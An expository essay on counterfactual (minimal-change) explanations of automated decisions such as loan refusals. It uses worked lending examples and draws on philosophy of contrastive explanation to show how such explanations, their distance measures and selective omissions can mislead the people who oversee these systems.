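# When minimal-change explanations of AI decisions mislead the people overseeing them

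## What a minimal-change explanation is and who relies on it

A minimal-change explanation states the smallest difference in someone's details that would have led an automated system to decide otherwise, such as "With an income of £38,000 you would have been approved." Most researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a case that did not occur. Huang and Grote observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) that it has become the standard way in machine-learning research to explain a decision to the person it affects. It takes little computation and anyone can read it. But it can be true and still give its reader the wrong idea of how the system decides, which matters most when the reader's job is to check the system.

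### From features to a decision

A lender cannot observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it uses information that tends to go with repayment, such as income or age. Each item is called a feature. A model is a rule, usually derived by a computer from records of past cases, that turns the features into a number called the score. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in lending, where the score is an estimated probability of repayment and the lender turns down everyone who scores below a threshold it has chosen. Choosing the threshold means choosing how much risk to take, and wherever the lender sets it, some people who would have repaid will be refused and some who will default will get a loan.

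Every possible applicant can be shown as a point on a map, with income along one axis and debts along the other. The threshold divides the map into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, separated by a line called the decision boundary. Real models use many more features, so the map has many more dimensions and the boundary may twist and fold, but the same idea applies. A minimal-change explanation describes a point on the other side of the boundary that is as close to the applicant as possible.

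A hypothetical lender scores applicants by taking their income in £ thousands, subtracting twice their debts in £ thousands, and subtracting another 20 if they live in a flagged postcode. It approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of £32,000, debts of £9,000 and a flagged postcode scores −6 and is refused. The lender would have approved the application if the applicant's income had been £6,000 higher, their debts £3,000 lower, or their postcode not flagged.

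| Applicant's details | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 32 − 18 − 20 | −6 | Refusal |
| Income of 38 instead of 32 | 38 − 18 − 20 | 0 | Approval |
| Debts of 6 instead of 9 | 32 − 12 − 20 | 0 | Approval |
| Unflagged postcode | 32 − 18 | 14 | Approval |

The lender's letter mentions only the income of £38,000. That figure is exact, because an income one pound lower would have meant a refusal if the other details stayed the same. Whether it is the *smallest* change depends on how change is measured. In pounds, the change needed in debts is smaller than the change needed in income (£3,000 against £6,000). As a share of the present figure, the change in income is smaller (19% against 33%). A change of postcode has no obvious size. Calling a change "minimal" therefore hides someone's choice of how to measure it.

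### How it differs from feature attribution

The main alternative is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. In SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, the model's average output plus all the contributions equals its output for the case being explained (*P²CE*, 2026).

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 8, and one applicant in four lives in a flagged postcode. The average score is then 40 − 16 − 5, or 19, and our applicant is 25 points below it. For a rule that only adds and subtracts, SHAP calculates each feature's share of the gap by multiplying its distance from the average by its weight. Income accounts for 8 of the 25 points, debts for 2 and the postcode for 15.

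The attribution therefore ranks first the one feature whose effect on this applicant is hardest to guess from the letter. Both accounts are correct, but they answer different questions. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP compares a prediction with a background population, whereas a minimal-change explanation concerns the step from this case to one particular alternative. If richer people began applying to the same lender, the attribution would change even though the rule and the applicant had not, while the £38,000 would stay the same. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) also note in *From What Ifs to Insights* that SHAP and similar methods explain a numerical score, while a minimal-change explanation explains the decision that follows from it. An applicant who learns that the postcode lowered the score by 15 points still has to find out what would have been enough to change the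 decision.

### The 2017 proposal

Shmueli and colleagues trace the technique to David Martens and Foster Provost's work on documents. To explain why a program had labelled a website as adult content, Martens and Provost found the words whose absence would have changed the label. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) extended the technique to decisions about people.

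Lawyers were then arguing over whether European data protection law gave people a right to an explanation, and most took an explanation to mean an account of a model's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues thought this was a poor goal, because companies had trade secrets to guard and large models had millions of internal settings that no lay reader could use. Even their small demonstration network, which predicted law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, had 941 settings. They proposed instead to describe how a decision depended on facts outside the model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The general form is that a person received a given score because certain variables had certain values, and that the score would have been different with other values for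 those variables *and all the rest held constant*.

They had three aims for the person receiving the explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to see what to change for a better result next time. To contest a decision, a person who suspects a mistake may have to check tens of thousands of items that a company holds about her, unless she knows which ones counted. If the explanation names income, she can check her income record first.

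The proposal was more modest than much of its later use. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people a varied set of explanations, so the lender's single sentence falls short. They conceded that such explanations may be insufficient when people need to understand how a system works or why it made a decision, and that the explanations do not provide the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a system is fair.

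They also pointed out that if the change that flips a decision includes the person's race, then the person's treatment depended on race, but a change that leaves race alone doesn't show that race played no part. Their law school example illustrates this. The data recorded each student as black or white, and each explanation described what would have given the student an average predicted grade. In the final version of the experiment, the explanations for the two black students changed both the entrance-exam score and race, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. All five predictions came from the same network, yet a white student reading her own explanation would have had no hint that race played any part in her prediction.

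### The person decided about and the person in charge of checking

The decision subject is the person whose case the system decides, and they may want an explanation for two different purposes. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision in future, from contestability, which means having information that can support a demand to revoke the decision already made. Someone seeking recourse treats the decision as correct and plans around it, while someone contesting it suspects it was wrong.

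The lender's letter is decent advice for recourse, but it may mislead the applicant if she wants to contest the decision. Suppose the lender has her debts on file as £9,000 when they are really £6,000, and she would have got the loan on the correct figure. The letter would lead her to check her income, which the lender has recorded correctly.

Huang and Grote describe Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired with one more year of experience, the smallest change by the system's measure. He would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on this second fact whether or not it is minimal, and that one explanation can't be expected to both advise an applicant and support a complaint. Advice has to concern things a person can change, which often rules out the grounds for a complaint, such as race or age.

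Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that even the right explanation would be enough to settle a complaint. Say an applicant shows that someone almost identical to her would have been approved, and say it is agreed that such similar people deserve the same decision. Then one of the two decisions is mistaken, but the explanation doesn't show which, and the mistake may be the other person's approval. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, and for that purpose, showing that a change of race flips the outcome seems ample. The two positions are compatible, since evidence can justify a review without settling the complaint.

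An overseer's position differs from that of either kind of applicant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene where necessary to reduce its risks. The work may be divided among an operator who watches single outputs, a specialist who reviews borderline cases, developers who track the system's behaviour over time and a compliance officer. Under the definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgement is not an overseer. Gaube and colleagues write that intervention requires both the control to act and the understanding to recognise when action is needed. An explanation can help only with the understanding.

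The lender's overseer has to understand whether the system decides on proper grounds, which is a question about the rule and everyone it applies to. Under this rule, any applicant whose income equals twice their debts, or exceeds that amount by less than 20, gets the loan in an unflagged postcode but not in a flagged one. Our applicant, with a margin of 14, is in this group. The lender could write to every refused applicant in the group about income, and every letter would be accurate, but a reviewer might read a thousand of them without seeing any mention of postcode.

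A careful reviewer could still catch it, because the letters to applicants with debts of £9,000 would give a required income of £38,000 at some addresses and £18,000 at others. But she would have to compare letters by debt and address, and would need a reason to do so.

### Three ways to mislead

The most obvious failure is an inaccurate description of how the system decides. If the lender had written that £36,000 would have been enough, the applicant could have earned that much and still scored −2. Researchers call a proposed change valid if it alters the decision when the system runs again, so raising income to £36,000 is not a valid change.

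A change can pass the test and still not be the smallest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that practical programs search by rules of thumb, which find a nearby point with a different decision but don't guarantee that it is the nearest. If the point is guaranteed to be the nearest, the reader learns that everyone closer to the applicant would have got the same decision as the applicant. Without that guarantee, she learns only the decision at one point. Günther and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible kinds of model, such as decision trees of unlimited depth, this rules out nothing about how the model treats any other finite collection of cases.

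Omission is different, because every word of the explanation may be true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant, Alice, whose lender, Bob, tells her that €10,000 more in income and two more years of work would have secured the loan. Being male, with nothing else changed, would also have secured it. Bob says he prefers explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have given her that one. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted. Because the advice worked, nothing in her experience would lead her to doubt the explanation.

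Bob is hiding something, but a provider can also leave things out in good faith. Some tools let the provider list which features may appear in an explanation, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that if the sensitive ones are off the list, the explanations will never reveal discrimination. A programmer might take gender and postcode off the list to be considerate, because applicants can do little about them. That would make the letters more useful to applicants but less useful to the compliance officer.

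Finally, a reader can draw a wrong conclusion from a true statement. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research on how people explain things to one another and found that they rarely expect a complete cause, but pick out one or two causes and treat these as the explanation. A reader with that habit is likely to conclude from a letter about income that income was the reason for the refusal, though the lender wrote only that a higher income would have been enough.

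Other mistaken conclusions concern the future. The applicant may take £38,000 as a target and reach it a year later, but score −2 because her debts have meanwhile risen to £10,000. According to Günther and colleagues, people who act on such explanations often assume that the decision's dependence on one feature will stay the same when the others change slightly. She may also infer that a higher income would make her a safer borrower. But the explanation describes only the model, which learned from correlations that may not reflect what makes people repay in the real world.

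Omissions and wrong conclusions often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the other. If the lender listed all three changes in its letter, the compliance officer would have the fact she lacked, but the applicant could still try to earn £38,000 and forget to watch her debts.

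## What the question "why this rather than that?" asks for

An applicant who asks a lender "Why did you refuse me?" usually has some comparison in mind. She may want to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it lent to a colleague on the same salary but not to her, or why it refused her this year after lending to her last year. She could ask all three questions in the same words, but the right answer to each may differ. Philosophers worked on this problem decades before people sought minimal-change explanations from computers, and their work helps to distinguish the questions such an explanation answers from those it doesn't.

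### Questions with a comparison built in

Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that explaining something means answering a why-question, so a theory of explanation requires a theory of why-questions. In his account, the person asking has in mind a topic (what happened), a contrast class (the topic together with the alternatives that did not happen) and a standard of relevance, which determines what kind of fact would count as an answer.

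People can easily misunderstand each other when the contrast class goes unstated. Miller (2018) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This is a good answer for someone who wonders why he robbed banks rather than grocery shops, but not for someone who wonders why he robbed banks rather than getting a job.

Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Khalifa gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. Suppose that she revised hard for all her exams and her classmate John revised for none. Suppose also that the chemistry exam consisted of calculations, which Jane enjoys, while the biology exam tested memory, which she finds hard. If we ask why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry, the answer is that she revised. If we ask why she did well in chemistry rather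 than in biology, the answer is that the chemistry exam consisted of calculations. Revision also helped cause her chemistry mark, but it doesn't answer the second question because she revised just as hard for biology. The calculations can't explain why she did better than John, who sat the same paper.

### Causal histories and the differences between them

Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his theory, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. A car crash may depend on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car, each with causes of its own. The full history is always too large to recite, so every answer to a why-question is partial. People who argue over whether the bald tyre or the drunk driver was *the* cause may agree about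 the history and just be picking out different parts of it for different purposes.

People can name a foil to indicate which part of an explanation they want. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped bring him to Melbourne, but it would equally have helped bring him to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to one rather than the other.

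Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a gap in this account. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have caused his trip to Melbourne and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it would pass the test. But it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Lipton proposed instead the difference condition, which requires an answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. An invitation from Oxford would be such a counterpart. Under this condition, a drought can explain why India had a famine one year rather than in other years. It can't explain why India had a famine and another drought-stricken country didn't, but a lack of food reserves might.

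A neighbour of the lender's applicant lives in the same flagged postcode and also owes £9,000, but earns £38,000 instead of £32,000 and got a loan. Only their incomes differ, so income explains why the lender refused the applicant but not the neighbour. The applicant also has a colleague with the same salary and debts who lives in an unflagged postcode. The colleague scores 14 and got a loan, and only the postcode can explain why the lender refused the applicant but not the colleague. The same refusal, under the same rule, therefore has two correct explanations, one based only on income and the other only on postcode.

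Lipton's explanation is that asking how things would have been different had an event not occurred is too vague to answer, because there are so many ways for an event not to occur. A foil makes the question more definite by holding fixed whatever the fact and the foil share. Choosing the neighbour holds the postcode fixed, and choosing the colleague holds income fixed. In conversation, the person asking chooses the foil, but when a program searches for the smallest change, whoever decided how it measures distance makes that choice. By writing "with an income of £38,000", the lender has in effect compared the applicant with her neighbour, though she may have been wondering about her colleague.

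### Foils in AI

Miller urged AI researchers to take up this work because most of them were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, so the foil is often what they expected, and the explainer can learn from it which part of the system the listener has misunderstood. The answer then has to cover only the difference between the fact and the foil, so the listener doesn't have to follow a long chain of causes and the explainer doesn't need to know all of them.

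He illustrates the idea with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. In his simplified scheme, a fly has five eyes, two wings and no stinger; a beetle has two eyes, two wings and no stinger; and a bee has five eyes, four wings and a stinger. If a user asks why the program labelled a picture as a fly rather than a beetle, the answer is that the insect has five eyes. If she asks why it chose a fly rather than a bee, the answer is that the insect has two wings and no stinger.

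Miller also distinguishes foils from counterfactuals, which researchers often call by the same name. A foil is another *outcome*, such as approval. A counterfactual, as theorists of causation use the word, is a situation in which a *cause* is absent or different, such as an income of £38,000 instead of £32,000. A minimal-change explanation starts from a foil and supplies a counterfactual that would bring it about. The applicant and the lender may therefore agree on the foil, while the lender picks a counterfactual unrelated to what puzzled the applicant.

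This is a particular risk when a system has only two possible outputs. Asking why something is a fly rather than a beetle narrows the answer to the eyes, but asking why a loan was refused rather than approved doesn't narrow it at all, because approval is just the absence of a refusal. Miller cites Lipton's argument that explaining why something happened rather than didn't happen amounts to giving all its causes. If a lender's program answers such a question with one change, the narrowing comes from its measure of distance, not from the foil.

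An applicant could narrow the question by asking, "Why did you refuse me but approve my colleague?" Miller's formal paper distinguishes "but" questions like this one, which compare two actual cases with different outcomes, from "rather than" questions, which compare one case's outcome with an outcome it did not have. The usual programs for finding minimal changes take only one person's details and a desired output, so the applicant cannot enter her colleague's details.

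People seldom state their foil, and a system that has to guess it may guess wrong. Some questions may have no foil. According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask a plain "why did this happen?" because they are curious how something came about, and that only an unbroken chain of causes will satisfy them.

### Taking a partial answer for a whole one

To show that an event had to happen, an explanation would have to include every condition that contributed to it. When the question names a foil, the explanation only has to include what made the difference between the fact and the foil. Lipton called this "sufficiency on the cheap". A contrastive explanation is therefore meant to be partial, and leaving out what the fact and foil have in common is not a flaw.

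But the causes in the background still affected the decision. The lender's rule takes 20 points from both the applicant and her neighbour because of their postcode. Comparing the two cancels this out, as it would any cause they share. So if a lender penalises everyone in a district, comparisons between people in that district will never reveal the penalty, however many a reviewer reads.

People are misled when they take the answer to "why this rather than that?" as the answer to "why did this happen?" An applicant who makes this mistake reads a letter about her income as giving the reason she was refused. A user of the insect program would make the same mistake if she heard "because it has five eyes" and believed she now knew why the program said "fly". Five eyes can't fully explain that answer, because a bee also has five eyes.

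An overseer may also need a different foil from the applicant's. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run, and removing one of those might leave him without a working car. He wants to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*. Similarly, a compliance officer needs to compare the decision with the one that an acceptable rule would have produced. She has no reason to compare every refusal with an approval, since a sound system refuses plenty of people. If an acceptable rule counts only income and debts, it gives the applicant 14 points and a loan, and the postcode explains why the actual rule refused her. A search for the smallest change in the applicant's details doesn't make this comparison, which changes the rule and keeps the applicant's details the same.

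### Woodward's demand for a general relation

The philosopher James Woodward set a stricter standard in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. He agreed that explaining an outcome always means explaining why it occurred rather than some alternative, but he required an explanation to include a generalisation as well as the particular conditions. The generalisation must correctly describe how the outcome would change if someone intervened on those conditions. Intervening on a condition means setting it from outside so that any effect on the outcome comes through that condition alone. For the lender, the generalisation is the scoring formula and the approval threshold, and the conditions are the applicant's income, debts and postcode. Anyone who has both can work out what the lender would have decided for any combination of income, debts and postcode.

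White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) find in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that minimal-change explanations fall well short of this standard. In their example, a bank's system refuses Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have approved him at $35,000. He can't tell from this whether each extra dollar would have brought him closer to approval or whether nothing would have changed until he reached $35,000. Nor can he tell whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They ask the reader to imagine physicists who collected such statements but never looked for the equations behind them.

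The lender's rule allows a rough test of their argument. If the applicant is told only that an income of £38,000 would have been just enough, she can't distinguish the real rule from one that ignores debts and postcodes and requires £38,000 from everybody. Suppose the lender adds that debts of £6,000 would also have been just enough, and that its rule only adds and subtracts. She can now work out that £6,000 more income has the same effect as £3,000 less debt, which gives her the complete rule for flagged postcodes like hers: income must exceed twice debts by £20,000. A third change, that she would have got the loan in an unflagged postcode, is less informative. It shows that the flag subtracts at least 6 points, but not that it subtracts 20.

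She could not have inferred any of this without knowing that the rule only adds and subtracts, which is itself a generalisation. So the test supports White and d'Avila Garcez, who claim only that such instances explain little *by themselves*. It also suggests that the same instances can be far more useful to a developer who knows what kind of model produced them than to an applicant who doesn't. If the model's boundary were highly irregular, even the developer would need many more than three instances.

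Explanations that supply the general relation can be inaccurate or too complicated for their readers. White and d'Avila Garcez favour a program called CLEAR, which fits an equation to the model's behaviour around a single case. In one example from a set of census records, changing a person's status to "married" moved the network's output to 0.57, whereas the equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports this error, but the equation is still only approximately true. White and d'Avila Garcez also concede that such equations may be too complicated for non-technical users, and that a bank customer might need no more than a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactual instances.

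### Real causes, but not all of them

*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) uses Woodward's definition of a cause but sets aside his demand for a generalisation. Under this definition, an input is a direct cause of the output if some possible change to it would change the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Baron then asks whether minimal-change explanations always identify real causes, and whether they always identify all of them.

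Baron concludes that these explanations always identify real causes. If changing one input flips the decision, that input fits the definition of a cause. If several inputs must change together, they jointly form a cause and each is part of it. But by Baron's wording, an irrelevant input can also be part of a cause. Suppose a program's explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £38,000 and a different phone number. That combination flips the decision, so the phone number counts as part of a cause, although the lender's rule doesn't use it. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which Miller recommends to AI researchers, excludes the phone number by requiring that a cause contain nothing irrelevant. A program that always found the smallest change would also leave out the phone number, but many programs can't guarantee that they find it.

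The explanations can leave out causes, because a program that reports only the nearest change will miss any other input that could have flipped the decision. Baron imagines a bank that rigs its measure of distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income, savings or debt. Race will then never appear in an explanation if one of the others could also have flipped the decision. Alex, a rejected applicant who suspects that his race counted against him, can't tell from the bank's answer whether a costly complaint would be worth making unless he is assured that the list of causes is complete.

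Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists. The first would be a searchable database of every input that was a cause or part of a cause, and the second would contain practical changes for next time. Nobody has shown that a computer could compile the first list for a large model. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to examine, each with many possible values. Even a complete list would show little about how much each cause mattered, since debt would appear on it even if only paying off all of it would have helped. And an input could be missing from the list of individual causes merely because another input would have led to the same refusal.

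### Partial explanations and mathematical ones

Lewis would not have accepted the standard that White and d'Avila Garcez apply, because he thought any true information about an event's causal history explains something. In his view, even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" explains something, since this rules out the possibility that somebody secretly gave the patient a different drug. By this measure, the lender's letter explains the refusal slightly.

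But Lewis also listed ways in which a true explanation can fail its recipient. It may contain too little, concern a part of the history she didn't ask about, or leave a false belief in place. These are better grounds for complaint than partiality alone. The lender's letters leave a false belief in place if a reviewer already thinks the system ignores postcodes. She also needs what Lewis called general explanatory information, which is about what the histories of many similar events have in common, and a single letter contains very little of that.

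Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, doubts that explaining a model's output involves causes. A trained model is a mathematical function, and the lender's formula no more causes the applicant's score than addition causes two and two to make four. The computer doing the calculation involves causes and effects, but the function would be the same on any machine, and he argues that people who want a model's output explained are asking about the function. If he is right, the causes Baron looks for are not, strictly speaking, what these people are asking about.

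Buijsman accepts that the output depends on the input, in that a different input could have given a different output, and he thinks this dependence can replace causation in Woodward's account. He then has to explain why the dependence runs in only one direction, since mathematicians can work through an equation from either end, and programs that look for minimal changes work backwards from the approval to the income that would secure it. He replies that any computer running the model has to process the input before it can produce the output. The complaint about single instances still applies if dependence replaces causation, because one input and its output are not enough to make a function, just as they are not enough to make a law of nature.

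The mathematical view also has a practical limit for an overseer. Buijsman notes that the abstract model and the running system will give the same answers as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works, but an overseer can't assume that. If a bug sends some applications to last year's model, she could understand the current function perfectly and still not know why the lender refused those people.

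## How the smallest change is found and how one is picked from many

Someone must tell the program which outcome to aim for, how to measure the size of a change and which features it may alter before it can search for the smallest change. These settings determine which feature the letter names, though they are not part of the model that made the decision. A lender can therefore choose between two true letters that name different features to the same applicant, without changing the rule used to refuse her.

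### The search objective

Training a model means comparing its outputs with the recorded results of past cases and adjusting its internal settings, called weights, to narrow the gap. Wachter and colleagues turned this process round, so that their search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the applicant's details instead. It looks for the altered details, x′, that make the following sum as small as possible:

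λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's real details, x′ for the altered details, and f(x′) for the model's score on the altered details. The target score, y′, is 0 for our lender, the lowest score it approves. The first term of the sum grows as the altered score moves away from the target. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the real and altered details. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts relative to the size of the change.

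If λ is too small, the search suggests a change that is too small to get the loan. Suppose the program may change only income, and counts each £10,000 as one unit of distance. With λ at 0.05, the best compromise is a rise of £5,000, which leaves the applicant with a score of −1 and no loan. With λ at 1 the rise is £5,950, and with λ at 10 it is £5,995. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. But an applicant whose score is close enough to end the search can still be refused. Our lender would turn the applicant down on an income of £37,995, so someone has to run the final figures through the model before they go into a letter.

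The search moves in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the sum. It can stop where no small step reduces the sum further, even if a lower sum exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other stopping points may also be valid changes, which can supply the varied set of explanations that they recommend.

### How to measure a change

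An extra £1,000 of income and an extra year in a job have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation. For income, this is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. A few very rich applicants hardly affect this measure.

Suppose the spread is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debts, and the lender counts a change of postcode as a distance of 1. The middle column of the table gives the distance of each change that would have secured the loan. The last column repeats the calculation for a pool of applicants whose debts have a spread of £6,000 instead.

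| Change | Distance with a debt spread of 4 | Distance with a debt spread of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Income £6,000 higher | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Debts £3,000 lower | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| Postcode not flagged | 1 | 1 |

The letter names income in the first case and debts in the second, although the applicant, the rule and her score of −6 are the same in both. Data about the other applicants could change a SHAP attribution. It can't change the figure of £38,000, but it can determine whether she sees that figure.

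The distance of 1 for the postcode can't come from the same formula. One applicant in four lives in a flagged postcode. If the data record a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, the middle value is 0 and most applicants have that value, so the spread is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. Somebody has to choose the distance instead. If they chose 0.4, the letter would be about her postcode in either case.

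The number of features in the letter depends on the measure. Adding up the scaled changes tends to produce short explanations, because the search puts the whole change into whichever feature changes the decision with the smallest scaled change. Squaring each scaled change before adding them makes one big change count for more than two moderate ones. With the original spreads and a fixed postcode, our applicant would then learn that she needed about £3,660 more income and £1,170 less debt.

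Wachter and colleagues tried several measures of the size of a change on their law school network. One white student had a grade-point average of 2.7 before law school and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, and the network predicted a below-average first year. The table shows what he would have needed for an average prediction, according to the search.

| Distance measure | Grade-point average | Exam score |
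|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first row would suggest to the student that his earlier grades held him back, while the last row would suggest that only the exam did. The first row also gives him a grade-point average he could not have, because American averages normally stop at about 4. For another student, the unscaled measure produced an average of −1.6.

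Some constraints on the search are unavoidable. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search at first proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so Wachter and colleagues restricted it to 0 or 1. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they kept every measurement within the range found in the data. These limits rule out only nonsensical values. A provider's list of permitted features is the same kind of constraint, but it can also rule out true facts.

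### What a valid change proves

A change is valid if making it, with everything else the same, would have altered the output. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, call such an explanation always "correct" in this sense. They consider this an advantage over feature attribution, which can give a high score to a feature that has almost no influence on the decision.

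The features left out of the explanation may have mattered as much as those included, or more. The distances of 0.6 for income and 1 for postcode measure only the size of each change, on a scale somebody chose. They don't show how much each feature contributed to the refusal, or whether either was necessary for it or part of a set of features sufficient for it.

Acting on an explanation can change features that were supposed to stay the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical lender that considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more may move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, and the lender may refuse her again. If she stayed in her job and waited for a pay rise, both features would improve, and she might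 qualify with a smaller rise than the explanation specified.

Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent, partly because people could use the explanations to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry needn't imply a mistake in another. If the lender has typed in the wrong debts, correcting them doesn't change the recorded income. The assumption therefore suits someone checking a file better than someone planning what to change over the next two years.

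A valid change also doesn't guarantee the same decision at values on the way to it or beyond it. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more. Someone told only that two years would have been enough might wait for six to be safe.

### Changes that cross the boundary without meaning anything

A model produces an output for any combination of details, including combinations unlike anything in its training data, where nothing in the data keeps the output sensible. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank telling a customer that he would have got credit if he had earned a negative amount of money. A search for the smallest change that leads to approval will return an impossible case like this if it is the nearest one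 the model approves.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues propose a test for whether a proposed change is justified. It is justified if the altered case can be connected, by an unbroken path that doesn't cross the decision boundary, to a real training case that has the same outcome and that the model classified correctly. If there is no such path, the altered case is in an isolated pocket that no real example supports. As an example, they trained a very simple model on artificial red and blue points. It classified 98% of new points correctly, but it also labelled as red a small square pocket that contained no red training points.

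To find out how common such pockets are, they found the nearest real case with the opposite outcome for each case and sampled many points within that distance. They then checked whether each point that flipped the decision could be linked to real data by a chain of small steps, and counted it as an unjustified change if it could not. Depending on the data and the model, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified change nearby. The highest figure came from records of criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby changes that flipped the decision were unjustified.

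Programs that search for explanations end up in these pockets less often than those figures suggest. Laugel and colleagues tested three such programs on the most exposed cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby changes were unjustified. Between 94% and 98% of the results were justified in the reoffending data, and between 84% and 100% in data on Boston house prices. The lowest figure, 63%, came from a small set of iris flower measurements. On this evidence, only a minority of explanations are unjustified even where the risk is greatest, but the experiments used data with few features, and the problem could be worse in models with thousands. Some kinds of model, including our lender's rule with its straight boundary, have no such pockets.

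An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Images are the extreme case, because a program can label a photograph differently after changes too faint for a person to see. Finding an adversarial example means searching for a small change that alters the output, as does finding a minimal-change explanation. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can otherwise differ.

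If minimal-change explanations and adversarial examples are the same mathematically, it is puzzling that only the first seem to explain a decision. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) attributes the difference to what the changes mean. An income of £38,000 means something to a reader, but a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels doesn't. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that the two also differ formally, in how the altered case relates to the right answer and in how much leeway there is over its closeness to the original. An adversarial example has to be a mistake. A doctored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a program that now labels it "cat" is wrong. A minimal-change explanation needn't involve a mistake, because an applicant who earned £38,000 might really be more likely to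 repay.

Freiesleben's first difference suggests a useful check on any explanation: whether the change would alter what the system is supposed to judge. If our lender's system would approve the applicant once she typed her phone number without spaces, that explanation would fail the check. It wouldn't belong in a letter about her finances, but a compliance officer would very much want to know about it.

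Laugel and colleagues want explanations to stay connected to real cases, because a physician cannot use an explanation that no medical case supports. They admit that no existing method produces explanations faithful to both the model and the data. Filtering out unjustified changes protects the physician but hides the model's faults from the developer.

Developers can use minimal changes to correct a model's faults. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image models that rely on irrelevant cues. For example, one well-known model for detecting pneumonia based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals' X-rays. When training data were scarce and the irrelevant cue was strong, generating minimally changed images and adding them to the training data was the most consistently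 effective method. Minimal changes can therefore help an overseer a great deal if she can examine many of them and retrain the model.

### Choosing one change from many

Even when the search excludes absurd changes, many valid ones usually remain, though most letters explaining a decision mention only one or two. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) say in *Explanation Hacking* that a complex model may have thousands of valid changes for a single decision.

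Brughmans and colleagues measured how much the choice of explanation method matters. They applied 12 methods to two kinds of model on 40 data sets, producing more than 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods looked for minimal changes, and the other two were SHAP and a method that produces if-then rules. They found "alarmingly high" disagreement about which features to mention. Someone with access to several methods could choose one that leaves out an unwelcome feature or includes a welcome one. The level of disagreement depended mainly on the data set and the type of search.

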